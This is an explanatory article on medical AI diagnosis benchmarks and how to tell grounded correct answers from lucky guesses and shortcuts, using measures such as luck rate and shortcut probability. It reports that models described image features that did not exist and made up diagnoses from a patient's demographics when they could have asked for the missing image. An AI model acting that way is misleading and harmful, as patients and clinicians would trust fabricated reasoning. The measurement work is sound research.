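# Shortcut and Lucky Correct Answers in Medical AI Diagnosis: Separating Grounded Correctness from Guessing in Benchmark Scores

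## How a diagnosis can be right without evidence

Medical AI diagnosis is the use of computer systems, today mostly large language models, to name the disease behind a patient's symptoms, test results or scans. Developers test such a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, and count how many it gets right. That count can include cases where the system named the right disease without using the evidence for it, or without receiving that evidence at all.

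The *New England Journal of Medicine* runs a picture quiz for doctors called the Image Challenge. One question asks for the diagnosis and offers five options: carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. All the information about the patient is in the photograph. In 2025, researchers gave the question to several models without the photograph, so the models had only the five disease names to go on. OpenAI's GPT-5 still chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis, a rare disease that affects skin and muscle.

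A model could easily have added a convincing explanation. Cleveland Clinic's *Heliotrope Rash* describes a dark or reddish-purple discoloration of the upper eyelids as a classic sign of dermatomyositis, and a model that has already picked that disease can mention the rash even without a picture of it. When the same researchers read models' explanations by hand, they found descriptions of image features that did not exist. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

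### What a benchmark records

A diagnosis benchmark is made up of cases, each containing the information the system receives about one real or invented patient. Each case comes with a question, usually about the most likely diagnosis, and the answer key lists the answers that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the system's answer matches the key.

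*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) scores models on Polish medical examination questions using only their final answers. The prompt told each model to pick one of five options and return only the selected answer in a machine-readable format, so an evaluator sees a single letter and not how the model arrived at it. The score is the percentage of answers that match the official key. Each question has one correct answer, so random guessing would score 20%.

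Text cases and image questions are two of the three common forms of diagnosis benchmark. In a text case, the system reads a written history with examination findings and laboratory values, much as a student does in a licensing exam. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* notes that language models have achieved high accuracy on the United States Medical Licensing Exam and on specialist board exams, but have done less well in simulated real-world scenarios. An image question adds a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide, and goes to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Widely used sets of image questions include VQA-RAD and SLAKE for radiology and PathVQA for pathology slides.

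The interactive work-up is closer to what happens in a clinic. The system starts with a complaint, such as chest pain, and has to ask for the history, order tests and read the results before giving a diagnosis. This produces a diagnostic trajectory, the ordered record of what the system asked for, received and concluded. An evaluator who scores only the final diagnosis ignores most of this record, and the earlier steps may well be worse than the final one. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* (2026) summarises a comparison of language models that scored parts of the diagnostic process separately. The models did better on the final diagnosis than in any other domain. They failed most often on the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far, because they settled on a single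 answer too early.

### Four outcomes and one score

An answer can be correct or incorrect, with or without supporting evidence, so each case has one of four outcomes. Each letter is the number of cases in its cell.

| | Passes a stated test of evidence support | Fails that test |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis** | *a*: grounded correct answer | *b*: ungrounded correct answer |
| **Wrong diagnosis** | *c*: the system used the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it | *d*: wrong, and without support |

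In the dermatomyositis item, a model that received the photograph, detected the eyelid rash and answered correctly would belong in *a*. GPT-5 without the photograph belongs in *b*. A model that detected the rash but mistook it for lichen planus would belong in *c*, and one that answered endocarditis without the photograph belongs in *d*.

With *N* cases, accuracy is (*a* + *b*) / *N*. Grounded accuracy, the share of all cases that are both correct and supported, is *a* / *N*. Two hypothetical systems could each score 70% on 100 cases, one with 60 grounded and 10 ungrounded correct answers, the other with 35 of each. The answer key can't distinguish them because it only shows whether each answer is correct (the table's rows). Determining whether an answer is grounded (the columns) takes an extra test, and the measures that researchers build on this table (luck rate, shortcut probability) depend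 heavily on which test they choose.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model. Two of the versions had further training that rewarded only correct final answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on medical questions with images. Both scored 63% on 100 questions from VQA-RAD, but they responded differently when the images were changed. When a plain grey square replaced each image, the text-trained version still scored 51%, while the image-trained version fell further, to 44%. Yet the image-trained version changed its answers less often when a randomly chosen image from the same benchmark replaced the right one, 29% of the time compared with 42% for the text-trained version. These differences are rough because the test had only 100 questions, and a random replacement image will sometimes leave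 the right answer unchanged.

### Five routes to an ungrounded correct answer

The simplest way to be right without evidence is to guess at random. On a question with five options and a missing skin photograph, a model that randomly picks lichen planus has a one in five chance of matching the answer key.

A model can also answer with whatever disease it associates most strongly with that sort of patient. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked popular language models to describe a medical image that he had deliberately left out. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports that 18% of the time, the models made up a diagnosis from the user's age, gender and race when they could have asked for the image. Anthropic's Claude answered melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis,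 an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for roughly 77% of young Black patients in questions about chest X-rays. A clinic would see these diseases less often, since most moles, for example, are harmless. But a benchmark score depends on how often a disease appears in the test, and exam writers tend to prefer moles that turn out to be melanoma, so this habit could easily raise a model's score.

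The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. If a question refers to "this mass" and offers one tumour and four infections, a model can pick the tumour with little or no use of the scan. Other patterns run across whole datasets. Zafar and colleagues point out that PathVQA frequently pairs a certain description of tissue with a specific diagnosis, so a model can learn the pairing and ignore the slide. The options can also reveal the answer, for instance when the correct one is regularly longer or more specific than the others.

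Memorisation of test items is harder to rule out. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, and public quizzes are often posted online with their answers. A model trained on text that included the dermatomyositis item could answer it from memory. GPT-5's answer is consistent with memorisation but does not prove it.

Finally, a model can reach the right diagnosis by using a feature of the image that has nothing to do with the disease. A scan may carry a marker that identifies the hospital, and if that hospital sees a lot of pneumonia, the marker predicts pneumonia. Older X-ray classifiers learned this shortcut. Because the model uses the image, its accuracy may collapse when the image is removed, so a test that only removes the image can make these answers look grounded.

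The general idea predates today's medical models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They applied the term to problems that others had studied as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, and compared shortcut learning to exams, where learning a chapter by rote tends to help on multiple-choice questions. For questions about images, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) traces this research back to 2016 work on language priors, the tendency to answer from the wording alone, and argues that accuracy on current medical datasets still overstates visual reasoning.

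### Telling luck, shortcuts and legitimate inference apart

Random choice is the only one of the five routes that relies on luck. The other four use a shortcut, a cue that predicts the benchmark's answer but is not the clinical evidence the question is meant to test. Distinguishing luck from shortcuts matters because they need different tests.

A model guessing blindly among five options has a 1/5 chance of being right once, a 1/25 chance of being right twice in a row, and a 1/125 chance of being right three times in a row. Repeating the question therefore exposes most lucky answers fairly quickly. But evaluators often run models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word and so tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. An arbitrary choice then looks stable until someone changes the prompt, for example by reordering the options.

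A model that relies on a shortcut will keep giving the same answer as long as the cue is present, so repeating the question only makes the answer look more reliable. To detect the shortcut, the tester has to remove the cue, which requires some idea of what it is. Reordering the options exposes a model that habitually chooses the second one, but does little to expose a model that remembers the name of the answer. Cropping a hospital marker out of an X-ray leaves the patient's age in the text, which the model could also use as a cue. A model that passes one such test may still be using a cue that the test didn't remove.

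In the dermatomyositis item, with the photograph still missing, the researchers moved dermatomyositis from second place to last. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini still chose it, so a simple preference for the second option cannot explain their answers. Another OpenAI model, o3, chose endocarditis both times. The researchers then restored the original order and replaced carcinoid syndrome with the word "unknown", which was now the right choice. GPT-5 switched to porphyria, and o3 switched to dermatomyositis. Perhaps the cue came from the particular set of five names, or perhaps some of these answers were unstable all along. The researchers recorded only one answer per model and version, so an evaluator would have to repeat each version many times to find out.

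Challenging a model's answer does not look like a good way to find out whether it used the image. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports a test on 60 items from the Italian State Examination, in which a model received either the real image or a blank placeholder and was then challenged on its answer. A made-up consensus for another option overturned 94.4% of answers with the real image and 98.1% without it. Vague doubt with no supporting argument overturned 62.5% and 51.8%, so the model changed its answer slightly less often without the image. Sixty items are too few to rule out a modest difference (for the made-up consensus, the upper bound is about ten percentage points). The model's own remarks were not much help either, as it flagged the blank image on 35 of the 60 items and declined to answer on only 4 to 6.

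Some correct answers given without the image are still sound. I.M. Matters (2016), a publication of the American College of Physicians, printed a text-only exam item whose answer is also dermatomyositis. The patient has a violet rash around the eyes and raised patches, called Gottron papules, over the small joints of the hands. Creatine kinase and aldolase, two enzymes that often rise when muscle is inflamed, are normal, and so is the electrical test of the muscles. The answer is amyopathic dermatomyositis, the form that spares the muscles. If someone added a photograph of the rash to this item and then removed it, a model's correct answer would still be sound because the text contains the decisive evidence.

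Disease frequency is a more awkward case, since doctors rely on it too, and should. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, puts it like this:

odds of the disease after a finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. A missing photograph provides no finding, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A system can properly report those prior odds and ask for the photograph. It goes wrong when it presents the most common disease as its reading of a photograph it never received, because it would give the same answer for every patient of the same age and sex, including those whose photograph shows something else.

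An evaluator has to decide what a question is meant to test before calling an answer a shortcut. This is easy for a bare quiz item, because the text gives no information about a patient. But many image questions include a long patient history, so a clinician must first judge whether the history alone would justify the diagnosis. If it would, a correct answer without the image is legitimate inference, and counting it as a shortcut would understate what the system can do.

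## Luck rate and shortcut probability: definitions, formulas and assumptions

Once an evaluator has decided what evidence a question requires, and has checked every correct answer for it, the counts in the earlier table turn into rates. The luck rate is the share of correct answers that lack support, with *a* again standing for supported correct answers and *b* for unsupported ones:

luck rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

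Despite its name, the luck rate counts shortcuts as well as chance. Grounded accuracy (*a* / *N*, where *N* is the number of cases) follows from ordinary accuracy and the luck rate:

grounded accuracy = accuracy × (1 − luck rate)

Shortcut probability comes from a different experiment, in which the evaluator runs every case twice, once with the decisive evidence and once without it. Only the cases that the model got right with the evidence count:

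shortcut probability = P(correct without evidence | correct with evidence)

The bar means "given that". If a model gets 800 cases right with the scans, and 320 of those 800 right without them, its shortcut probability is 320/800, or 40%. Some of the 320 will be plain guesses, which need a separate correction. The evaluator needs case-by-case results to calculate the shortcut probability, because the two accuracy scores alone are not enough. Over 1,000 cases, a model that scores 80% with the scans and 40% without them could have 200 to 400 cases right both times, so its shortcut probability could be between 25% and 50%.

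A model can have a high luck rate and a low shortcut probability, or the reverse. A model that relies on a hospital marker in an X-ray fails a good support test, so its luck rate is high, but its accuracy drops sharply without the image, so its shortcut probability is low. If the patient histories happen to reveal the diagnosis, a model that reads every scan properly can have a low luck rate and a high shortcut probability.

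"Luck rate" and "shortcut probability" are not standard terms in research on diagnosis, and papers use different names for similar ratios. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge symptoms of depression from interview transcripts, and uses "hit caliber" for the share of correct predictions without support in the transcript. For example, a model might predict that a person has no trouble sleeping, and match that person's recorded score, when nobody in the interview mentioned sleep. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark where agents track down faults in data systems, uses "conditional unsupported rate" for the same kind of ratio. *EvidenceRL* (2026) reports the complement, the share of correct diagnoses that have good support, as "faithfulness", and uses "lucky guess" only for correct answers that the evidence contradicts. Comparing papers therefore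 requires checking the numerator and denominator of each ratio.

### Two models on 1,000 cases

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 1,000 cases to two hypothetical models and applies the same support test to both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 720 |
| Correct and supported | 560 | 650 |
| Correct and unsupported | 240 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Grounded accuracy | 56% | 65% |
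| Luck rate | 30% (240/800) | 9.7% (70/720) |
| Unsupported correct answers as a share of all cases | 24% | 7% |

Model A is 8 points ahead of model B on accuracy but 9 points behind on grounded accuracy. Model A's 240 unsupported answers are correct and do no harm on these 1,000 cases. However, it is unknown whether such answers would also be correct for other patients, where the cues or luck behind them may be missing.

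Real models can also change rank in this way. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 vision-language models questions about scientific figures and checked the facts in each model's explanation. On 251 questions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 72.1% correctly and GPT-5.4 mini 71.3%, a difference of two questions. When answers also needed the right supporting facts, GPT-5.4 mini led by 62.5% to 57.4%, a difference of 13 questions. These were not diagnosis questions, and the grader was another language model, GPT-6 Astra. The check also covered only what the models wrote, so GPT-5.4 mini may be better at explaining its answers but no better at reading figures.

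### Dividing by correct answers or by all cases

The last two rows of the table divide the number of unsupported correct answers by different totals. The luck rate divides it by the number of correct answers, giving the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer lacks support. The other row divides it by the number of all cases, giving the chance that a randomly chosen case ends in an unsupported correct answer. This equals accuracy minus grounded accuracy (for model A, 80% − 56% = 24%), and it can fall just because a model gets more cases wrong.

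The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models, as results from Kwok and colleagues show. Each model had 128 attempts at finding the cause of a data fault. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88 times, 13 of them without enough evidence, and Grok 4.5 was right 39 times, 9 of them without enough evidence. As a share of all attempts, unsupported correct answers make up 10.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.0% for Grok 4.5, so Grok looks more careful because it got fewer answers right. As a share of correct answers, the figures are 14.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 23.1% for Grok 4.5.

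The choice of denominator matters more when a model may decline to answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini make 87 symptom judgements from the interviews. When asked directly, it made a correct but unsupported prediction in 48.3% of them. A second prompt told the model to set out its evidence first and decline if that was insufficient. With this prompt, correct but unsupported predictions fell to 36.8% of all judgements, but the model declined 47.1% of the judgements, and the unsupported share of its correct predictions rose from 80.8% to 88.9%. That rise may be noise, because the sample is small and the researchers ran each prompt only once, but the fall across all judgements is still not evidence of better grounding. Xu and colleagues therefore report both ratios, together with how often the model declined.

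Accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), which covers models that receive a patient's evidence piece by piece, separates accuracy over submitted diagnoses from accuracy over all cases. A model that submits diagnoses for 50 of 100 cases and gets 45 right has 90% accuracy over submitted diagnoses and 45% over all cases. Grounded accuracy should use all cases, since otherwise a model could raise it by skipping the hard ones.

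### How much evidence counts as support

So far we have treated "supported" as yes or no, but a model often has only some of the evidence. Calculating the luck rate therefore requires a cut-off for how much evidence counts as support, and the choice of cut-off can change the rate a great deal.

Kwok and colleagues have an unusually clean way of listing the required evidence, because they plant the faults themselves. In one of their examples, a company dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the right figure is $127 million. The cause is a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The required evidence consists of three objects that link the cause to the symptom: the exchange rates, the payments converted with them and the revenue table built from those payments. For each attempt they calculate

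evidence recall = required items inspected / all required items

and they call a correct answer a lucky guess when recall is below one half. Two agents in the example both blame the exchange-rate table. One covered all three items and gets credit for a grounded diagnosis. The other covered one of the three, so its answer counts as a lucky guess.

The cut-off of one half is a convention, so the luck rate was also recalculated with other cut-offs, over 20,026 attempts. Accuracy was 59.2% at every cut-off tested, since the cut-off does not affect which answers are correct.

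| Cut-off | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck rate | 0% | 0.5% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 41.1% | 69.7% | 70.1% | 78.6% | 79.2% |

The luck rate for the same answers ranges from almost zero to nearly 80%, depending on the cut-off. The jump between cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 means that more than a quarter of the correct answers had a recall of at least 0.5 but below 0.6. Many of these probably had a recall of exactly 0.5, because a short list allows only a few values (with two required items, an agent can only cover none, half or all). The order of the fault types, from easiest to hardest to guess, was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between cut-offs. So it seems reasonable to compare fault types within this benchmark, but not to compare its 41% luck rate with one from a benchmark that uses a different cut-off.

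In medicine, counting items is also a crude measure of support because some findings matter far more than others. Suppose the list for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, has four items: sudden breathlessness, a swollen calf, a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) and a CT scan that shows the clot. An agent that collects the first three has a recall of 75% and passes, although those findings together only justify ordering the scan. An agent that goes straight to the scan confirms the diagnosis but fails with a recall of 25%. An evaluator could mark the scan as essential, or accept several different lists. Setting the cut-off at 100% gives a stricter figure, fully supported accuracy, but would still fail the second agent. Even with planted faults, Kwok and colleagues found 7 tasks out of 64 where an agent following one sensible route could fall below their cut-off.

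All of this assumes that people agree on what belongs on the list and how to count it. In the depression interviews, "I had terrible insomnia in college" is not evidence about a person's sleep now, and neither is a remark about someone's mother. Such rules are hard to apply consistently. When Xu and colleagues compared their automated labels with an older set of human labels on 29 judgements, agreement ranged from 27.6% to 79.3%, depending on how they settled one rule about time.

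Evaluators also differ in what they require of the evidence. *EviDx* (2026) checks separately whether an agent obtained a piece of evidence and whether it used that evidence in its final reasoning, and each check would give a different luck rate. Lu and colleagues distinguish false statements in an explanation from missing ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 190 correct answers, of which 16 had a factual error in the explanation and another 8 had incomplete support. Its luck rate is therefore 8.4% if only factual errors count and 12.6% if incomplete support also counts.

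### Correcting for grader error

Someone also has to judge each correct answer as supported or unsupported. Clinicians are slow and expensive, so this job often goes to a model grader, a language model that stands in for them. Graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported answers that the grader flags as unsupported, and specificity is the share of truly supported answers that it passes. The observed luck rate therefore mixes correct flags with false alarms:

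observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction comes from disease screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

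For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the formula corrects an observed luck rate of 30% to (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 29%, which is a small change. It corrects an observed rate of 12% to (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about 3%. This grader would flag 10% of answers even if all of them were fully supported, so an observed 12% is barely above the false-alarm rate. If model B's 9.7% had come from this grader, the formula would give slightly less than zero. Since a rate can't be negative, the evaluator would report zero and suspect either chance or a wrong value for the specificity.

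Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derived the direction of the error in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For this grader, the raw figure is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

A grader that misses most defects causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that model graders checking transaction agents for defects have a sensitivity of about 0.2. If such a grader reports a 10% defect rate and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 50%. If it reports almost no defects, that is weak evidence that there are few. The paper gives the 50% figure only as an illustration, because it measured sensitivity on kinds of defect rather than on individual conversation turns.

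The correction requires the grader's error rates, which the evaluator estimates by having people label a sample of the same answers. Estimating the rates from a sample adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use the following variance, where *p* is the observed rate, *r* is the corrected rate and *n* is the number of answers the grader judged. The human-labelled sample contains *m*₀ supported and *m*₁ unsupported answers, and "sens" and "spec" stand for the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

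variance of *r* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *r*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Suppose clinicians labelled 100 supported answers to estimate the specificity of 0.9 and 100 unsupported answers to estimate the sensitivity of 0.8. For an observed rate of 30% over 800 correct answers, the corrected rate is 29%, with a 95% interval from roughly 20% to 37%. For an observed rate of 12% over 720 correct answers, the corrected rate is 3%, with an interval from zero to about 12%. Most of the uncertainty in the second case comes from the specificity, so clinicians with more time should label more supported answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample to decide how to split the rest.

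*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a different task, in which GPT-5.4 classified pairs of peer-review comments as similar or not. On 164 calibration pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers resampled the papers and redrew the error rates 10,000 times to get an interval. Their method assumes that the error rates from the 164 pairs hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

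That assumption can fail badly when an evaluator compares two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model graders mark exam answers from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. He measures each grader by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Because the correction divides by this number, a small value magnifies every error. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

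In the example above, if the grader's specificity is 0.95 on model B's answers instead of 0.9, perhaps because model B writes clearer explanations, an observed luck rate of 12% means a true rate of about 9%, three times the earlier estimate. An evaluator who compares luck rates should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

Adding more model graders may not help much. Xu and colleagues found that five grader set-ups mostly agreed with each other, but together supplied only about as much information as 1.4 independent graders. When they deliberately changed the evidence, such as by moving a symptom to another person, human annotators recognised the right result 80% to 92% of the time, compared with 4% to 28% for individual model graders. Even so, rescoring the models' predictions with human labels moved the average luck rate only from 81.8% to 79.1%. The rate may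 have changed little because few transcripts contained enough evidence in the first place, so it might change more on a benchmark with more evidence.

### How many correct answers are enough

The sample size for a luck rate is the number of correct answers, not the number of cases. Model A's 30% luck rate is based on 800 correct answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 33%, ignoring grader error. A weak model can produce too few correct answers for a precise estimate.

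Kwok and colleagues had this problem with a small open model, Qwen3-30B, which found the right cause in only 5 of 128 attempts. Three of those 5 answers lacked support, for a luck rate of 60%. After extra training that rewarded gathering evidence, the model again got 5 right, but only 1 lacked support, so the luck rate fell to 20%. That drop comes from just two answers, and Kwok and colleagues found no significant difference in their own test (p = 0.63). The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 5 is about 15% to 95%.

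Bootstrapping is a common way to get an interval. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as resampling within a dataset and recalculating the metric each time. For a luck rate, the evaluator should resample from all the cases, including those the model got wrong, because the number of correct answers is uncertain too. If the model attempted each case more than once, the evaluator should resample all the attempts at a case as a group. The 128 attempts per model in *DataTrace* are 64 tasks done twice, so they carry less information than 128 separate tasks would.

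### What a luck rate describes

A luck rate depends on the model, the benchmark and the support test. The two interview collections that Xu and colleagues used show the benchmark's effect most clearly. Transcripts contained enough evidence for 74.1% of the symptom judgements in PDCH, a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but for only 1.9% in E-DAIC, a set of English interviews. Because the evidence is so often missing from E-DAIC, a correct answer there will nearly always count as unsupported, however carefully the model reads the transcript.

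Across both collections, 82.8% of the judgements lacked sufficient evidence, and the luck rates of the three models, each tested with four kinds of prompt, ranged from 69.2% to 96.9%. Xu and colleagues point out that this pattern is expected if the rates differ mainly because the models answered different judgements, not because they used evidence better or worse. Reporting a luck rate of 81% for GPT-5-mini without naming the benchmark and the test would be misleading, because much of that figure reflects the transcripts.

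A luck rate also does not show what caused an answer. A model may have relied on sound evidence that the evaluator left off the list, and its answer would count as unsupported. An agent can also pass the test by opening the CT report, yet name the disease it would have named anyway from the patient's age. Kwok and colleagues say that their measure covers what an agent inspected, not what its answer depended on. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical image questions, treats cues flagged by software only as candidate shortcuts, because the same cue can be valid evidence in one question and a shortcut in another.

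A luck rate can still help locate a cause. In *DataTrace*, all 75 unsupported correct answers from the main models came from the 326 correct diagnoses where the system had reported an explicit failure, and none came from the 105 where the data had gone wrong silently. This suggested that the wording of the failure could be a shortcut, since an error message can name the faulty column. Kwok and colleagues tested this by changing what the agents saw. Hiding the logs made little difference as long as the precise description of the symptom remained. When they also made the description vague, both accuracy and lucky guessing fell, which is much better evidence of a shortcut than the luck rate alone.

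Researchers can also design a test so that an unsupported answer can be right only by chance. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), which tests language models with access to tools, each question has two hidden versions that look identical until the model requests a missing value. The same answer is right in one version and wrong in the other. In one experiment with 64 cases, a program fetched the missing value whenever a model answered without it, which happened 21 times. Ten of those answers were wrong, and the models corrected all of them. The other eleven had been right by luck, and the models kept them once they had the supporting value.

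Shortcut probability is closer to a causal test because the evaluator removes the evidence, but it also has a limitation. It shows that the model can answer correctly without the evidence, but doesn't show whether the model ignores the evidence when it has it. For example, GPT-5 named dermatomyositis without the photograph. Given the photograph, it might have recognised the rash and based its answer on that, and the item would still count towards its shortcut probability.

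## Random guessing and clues in the answer options

Any multiple-choice score can include lucky guesses. The simplest way to estimate how many is to assume that, for each question, a model either always answers correctly or picks an option at random.

### Knowing or guessing

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and each question has *m* options. The model guesses on the remaining share, 1 − *k*, and one guess in *m* is right. Its accuracy *p* is therefore

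*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

A model that scores 60% on five-option questions has *k* = (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80 = 50%. Out of 100 questions, it answers 50 from knowledge and guesses on the other 50, getting 10 of those right, so one in six of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

Examiners can apply the same correction during marking by deducting 1/(*m* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With five options, the deduction is a quarter of a point, so 60 right and 40 wrong answers score 60 − 10 = 50. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, because the 1/5 chance of gaining a point is offset by the 4/5 chance of losing a quarter of a point.

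The correction for guessing is small for strong models on questions with many options, and larger on questions with few. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* (2026) tested recent models on thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking scored 93.5% on the true-false questions. Guesses on such questions are right as often as wrong on average, so subtracting one lucky guess for each wrong answer lowers the score to about 87%.

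The formula can also correct a shortcut probability for guessing. In the earlier example, a model got 320 of 800 questions right without the scans. If those questions had five options, the corrected shortcut probability is (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80 = 25%, so about 200 of the 320 correct answers need an explanation other than chance.

Changing the number of options gives a rough test of the formula, which predicts that accuracy will fall by (1 − *k*)/6 when going from two options to three, and by half as much, (1 − *k*)/12, when going from three to four. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added wrong options one at a time to questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the United States licensing exam. Accuracy fell by 14 points and then 7 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, and by 7 and then 4 for the largest, which is close to the prediction. On harder clinical cases from the *Journal of the American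 Medical Association* (JAMA), the largest model's accuracy fell by 10 points and then 7. The second drop was larger than blind guessing would predict, perhaps because the last wrong option was a tempting diagnosis.

### When guesses are not blind

A model that can't work out the answer can often still rule out some options. Suppose it can work out 40% of the answers on a five-option test, and narrows every other question down to two options before picking one at random. It will score 40% + 30% = 70%. The formula gives *k* = 62.5%, which implies that about one in nine correct answers was lucky, when the real share is three in seven.

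The formula can also underestimate what a model knows. A model can score below chance when it consistently favors a wrong answer or when the prompt misleads it. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested Meditron3-70B, a medical model, on five-option exam questions. With a prompt that included a sample answer, it averaged 16.8%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the formula would give a negative estimate of its knowledge. The average rose to 55.8% when the researchers removed the sample and restricted the model's output to valid answers.

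### Repeating questions with the options shuffled

A more direct check is to ask each question several times, with the options in a new random order each time. The evaluator has to compare the text of the chosen option, not its letter. With four options, a model that guesses at random answers correctly in all three of three runs 1.6% of the time, while a model that can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the others does so 12.5% of the time. A shortcut that doesn't depend on the order of the options can also lead to the correct answer in every run, so this check can't distinguish it from real knowledge.

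Shuffling can also show whether the know-or-guess formula fits. A model with 60% accuracy on four options has *k* = 46.7%, so under the formula it should pass three runs on about 47.5% of questions. If it passes on 57%, fewer of its correct answers come from blind guessing than the formula implies, and it probably repeats many of its errors across runs. The extra passes could still come from either knowledge or shortcuts. Requiring three correct runs also misses some known answers, since a model that knows an answer but slips on 5% of runs will pass only 86% of the time.

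*When AI models take the exam* tested five models twice on final exams in four clinical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain in 2025. Agreement between the two runs, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 means all answers matched. The answers apparently varied little at random, but the models could still have relied on shortcuts.

### Seven versions of the same question

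Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined shuffling with several other changes. They took four-option questions from MedQA, from a set of Indian medical entrance exams called MedMCQA, and from the medical parts of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They then gave models seven versions of each question:

- the original
- the correct option moved to last place
- no letters in front of the options
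- Roman numerals in place of the letters
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options
- the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options"
- no options at all, so the model has to write its own answer.

Their two measures are ReAcc, the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions, and ReCon, the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. The table shows averages over the three sources, in percent.

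| Model | Written answer | Five versions that list the correct option | "None" version | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 80.8 to 90.6 | 64.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 81.8 to 87.1 | 63.5 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6 | 82.2 to 89.0 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 72.0 | 47.5 to 65.5 | 29.4 | 12.9 | 19.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.9 | 40.7 to 64.6 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

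Most of the gap between GPT-5-mini's best score (90.6%) and its ReAcc (58.0%) comes from one unusual task, the "None" version, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model guessed. A model's ReAcc can't exceed its score on the hardest version, and GPT-5-mini scored 64.1% on "None". Part of the remaining gap may be ordinary variation between runs, because each model answered each version only once and the reasoning models ran with some randomness.

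ReCon is useful because it also counts stable mistakes. GPT-5-mini's ReCon is about 5 points above its ReAcc, so on roughly one question in twenty it gave the same wrong answer every time rather than guessing at random.

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the questions and gave three of the models only the options. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5-mini scored as high as 44.1% on MedQA, where the hidden text is often a long patient history. Applying the know-or-guess formula to that score would imply that the model knew the answers to a quarter of the questions without seeing any of them.

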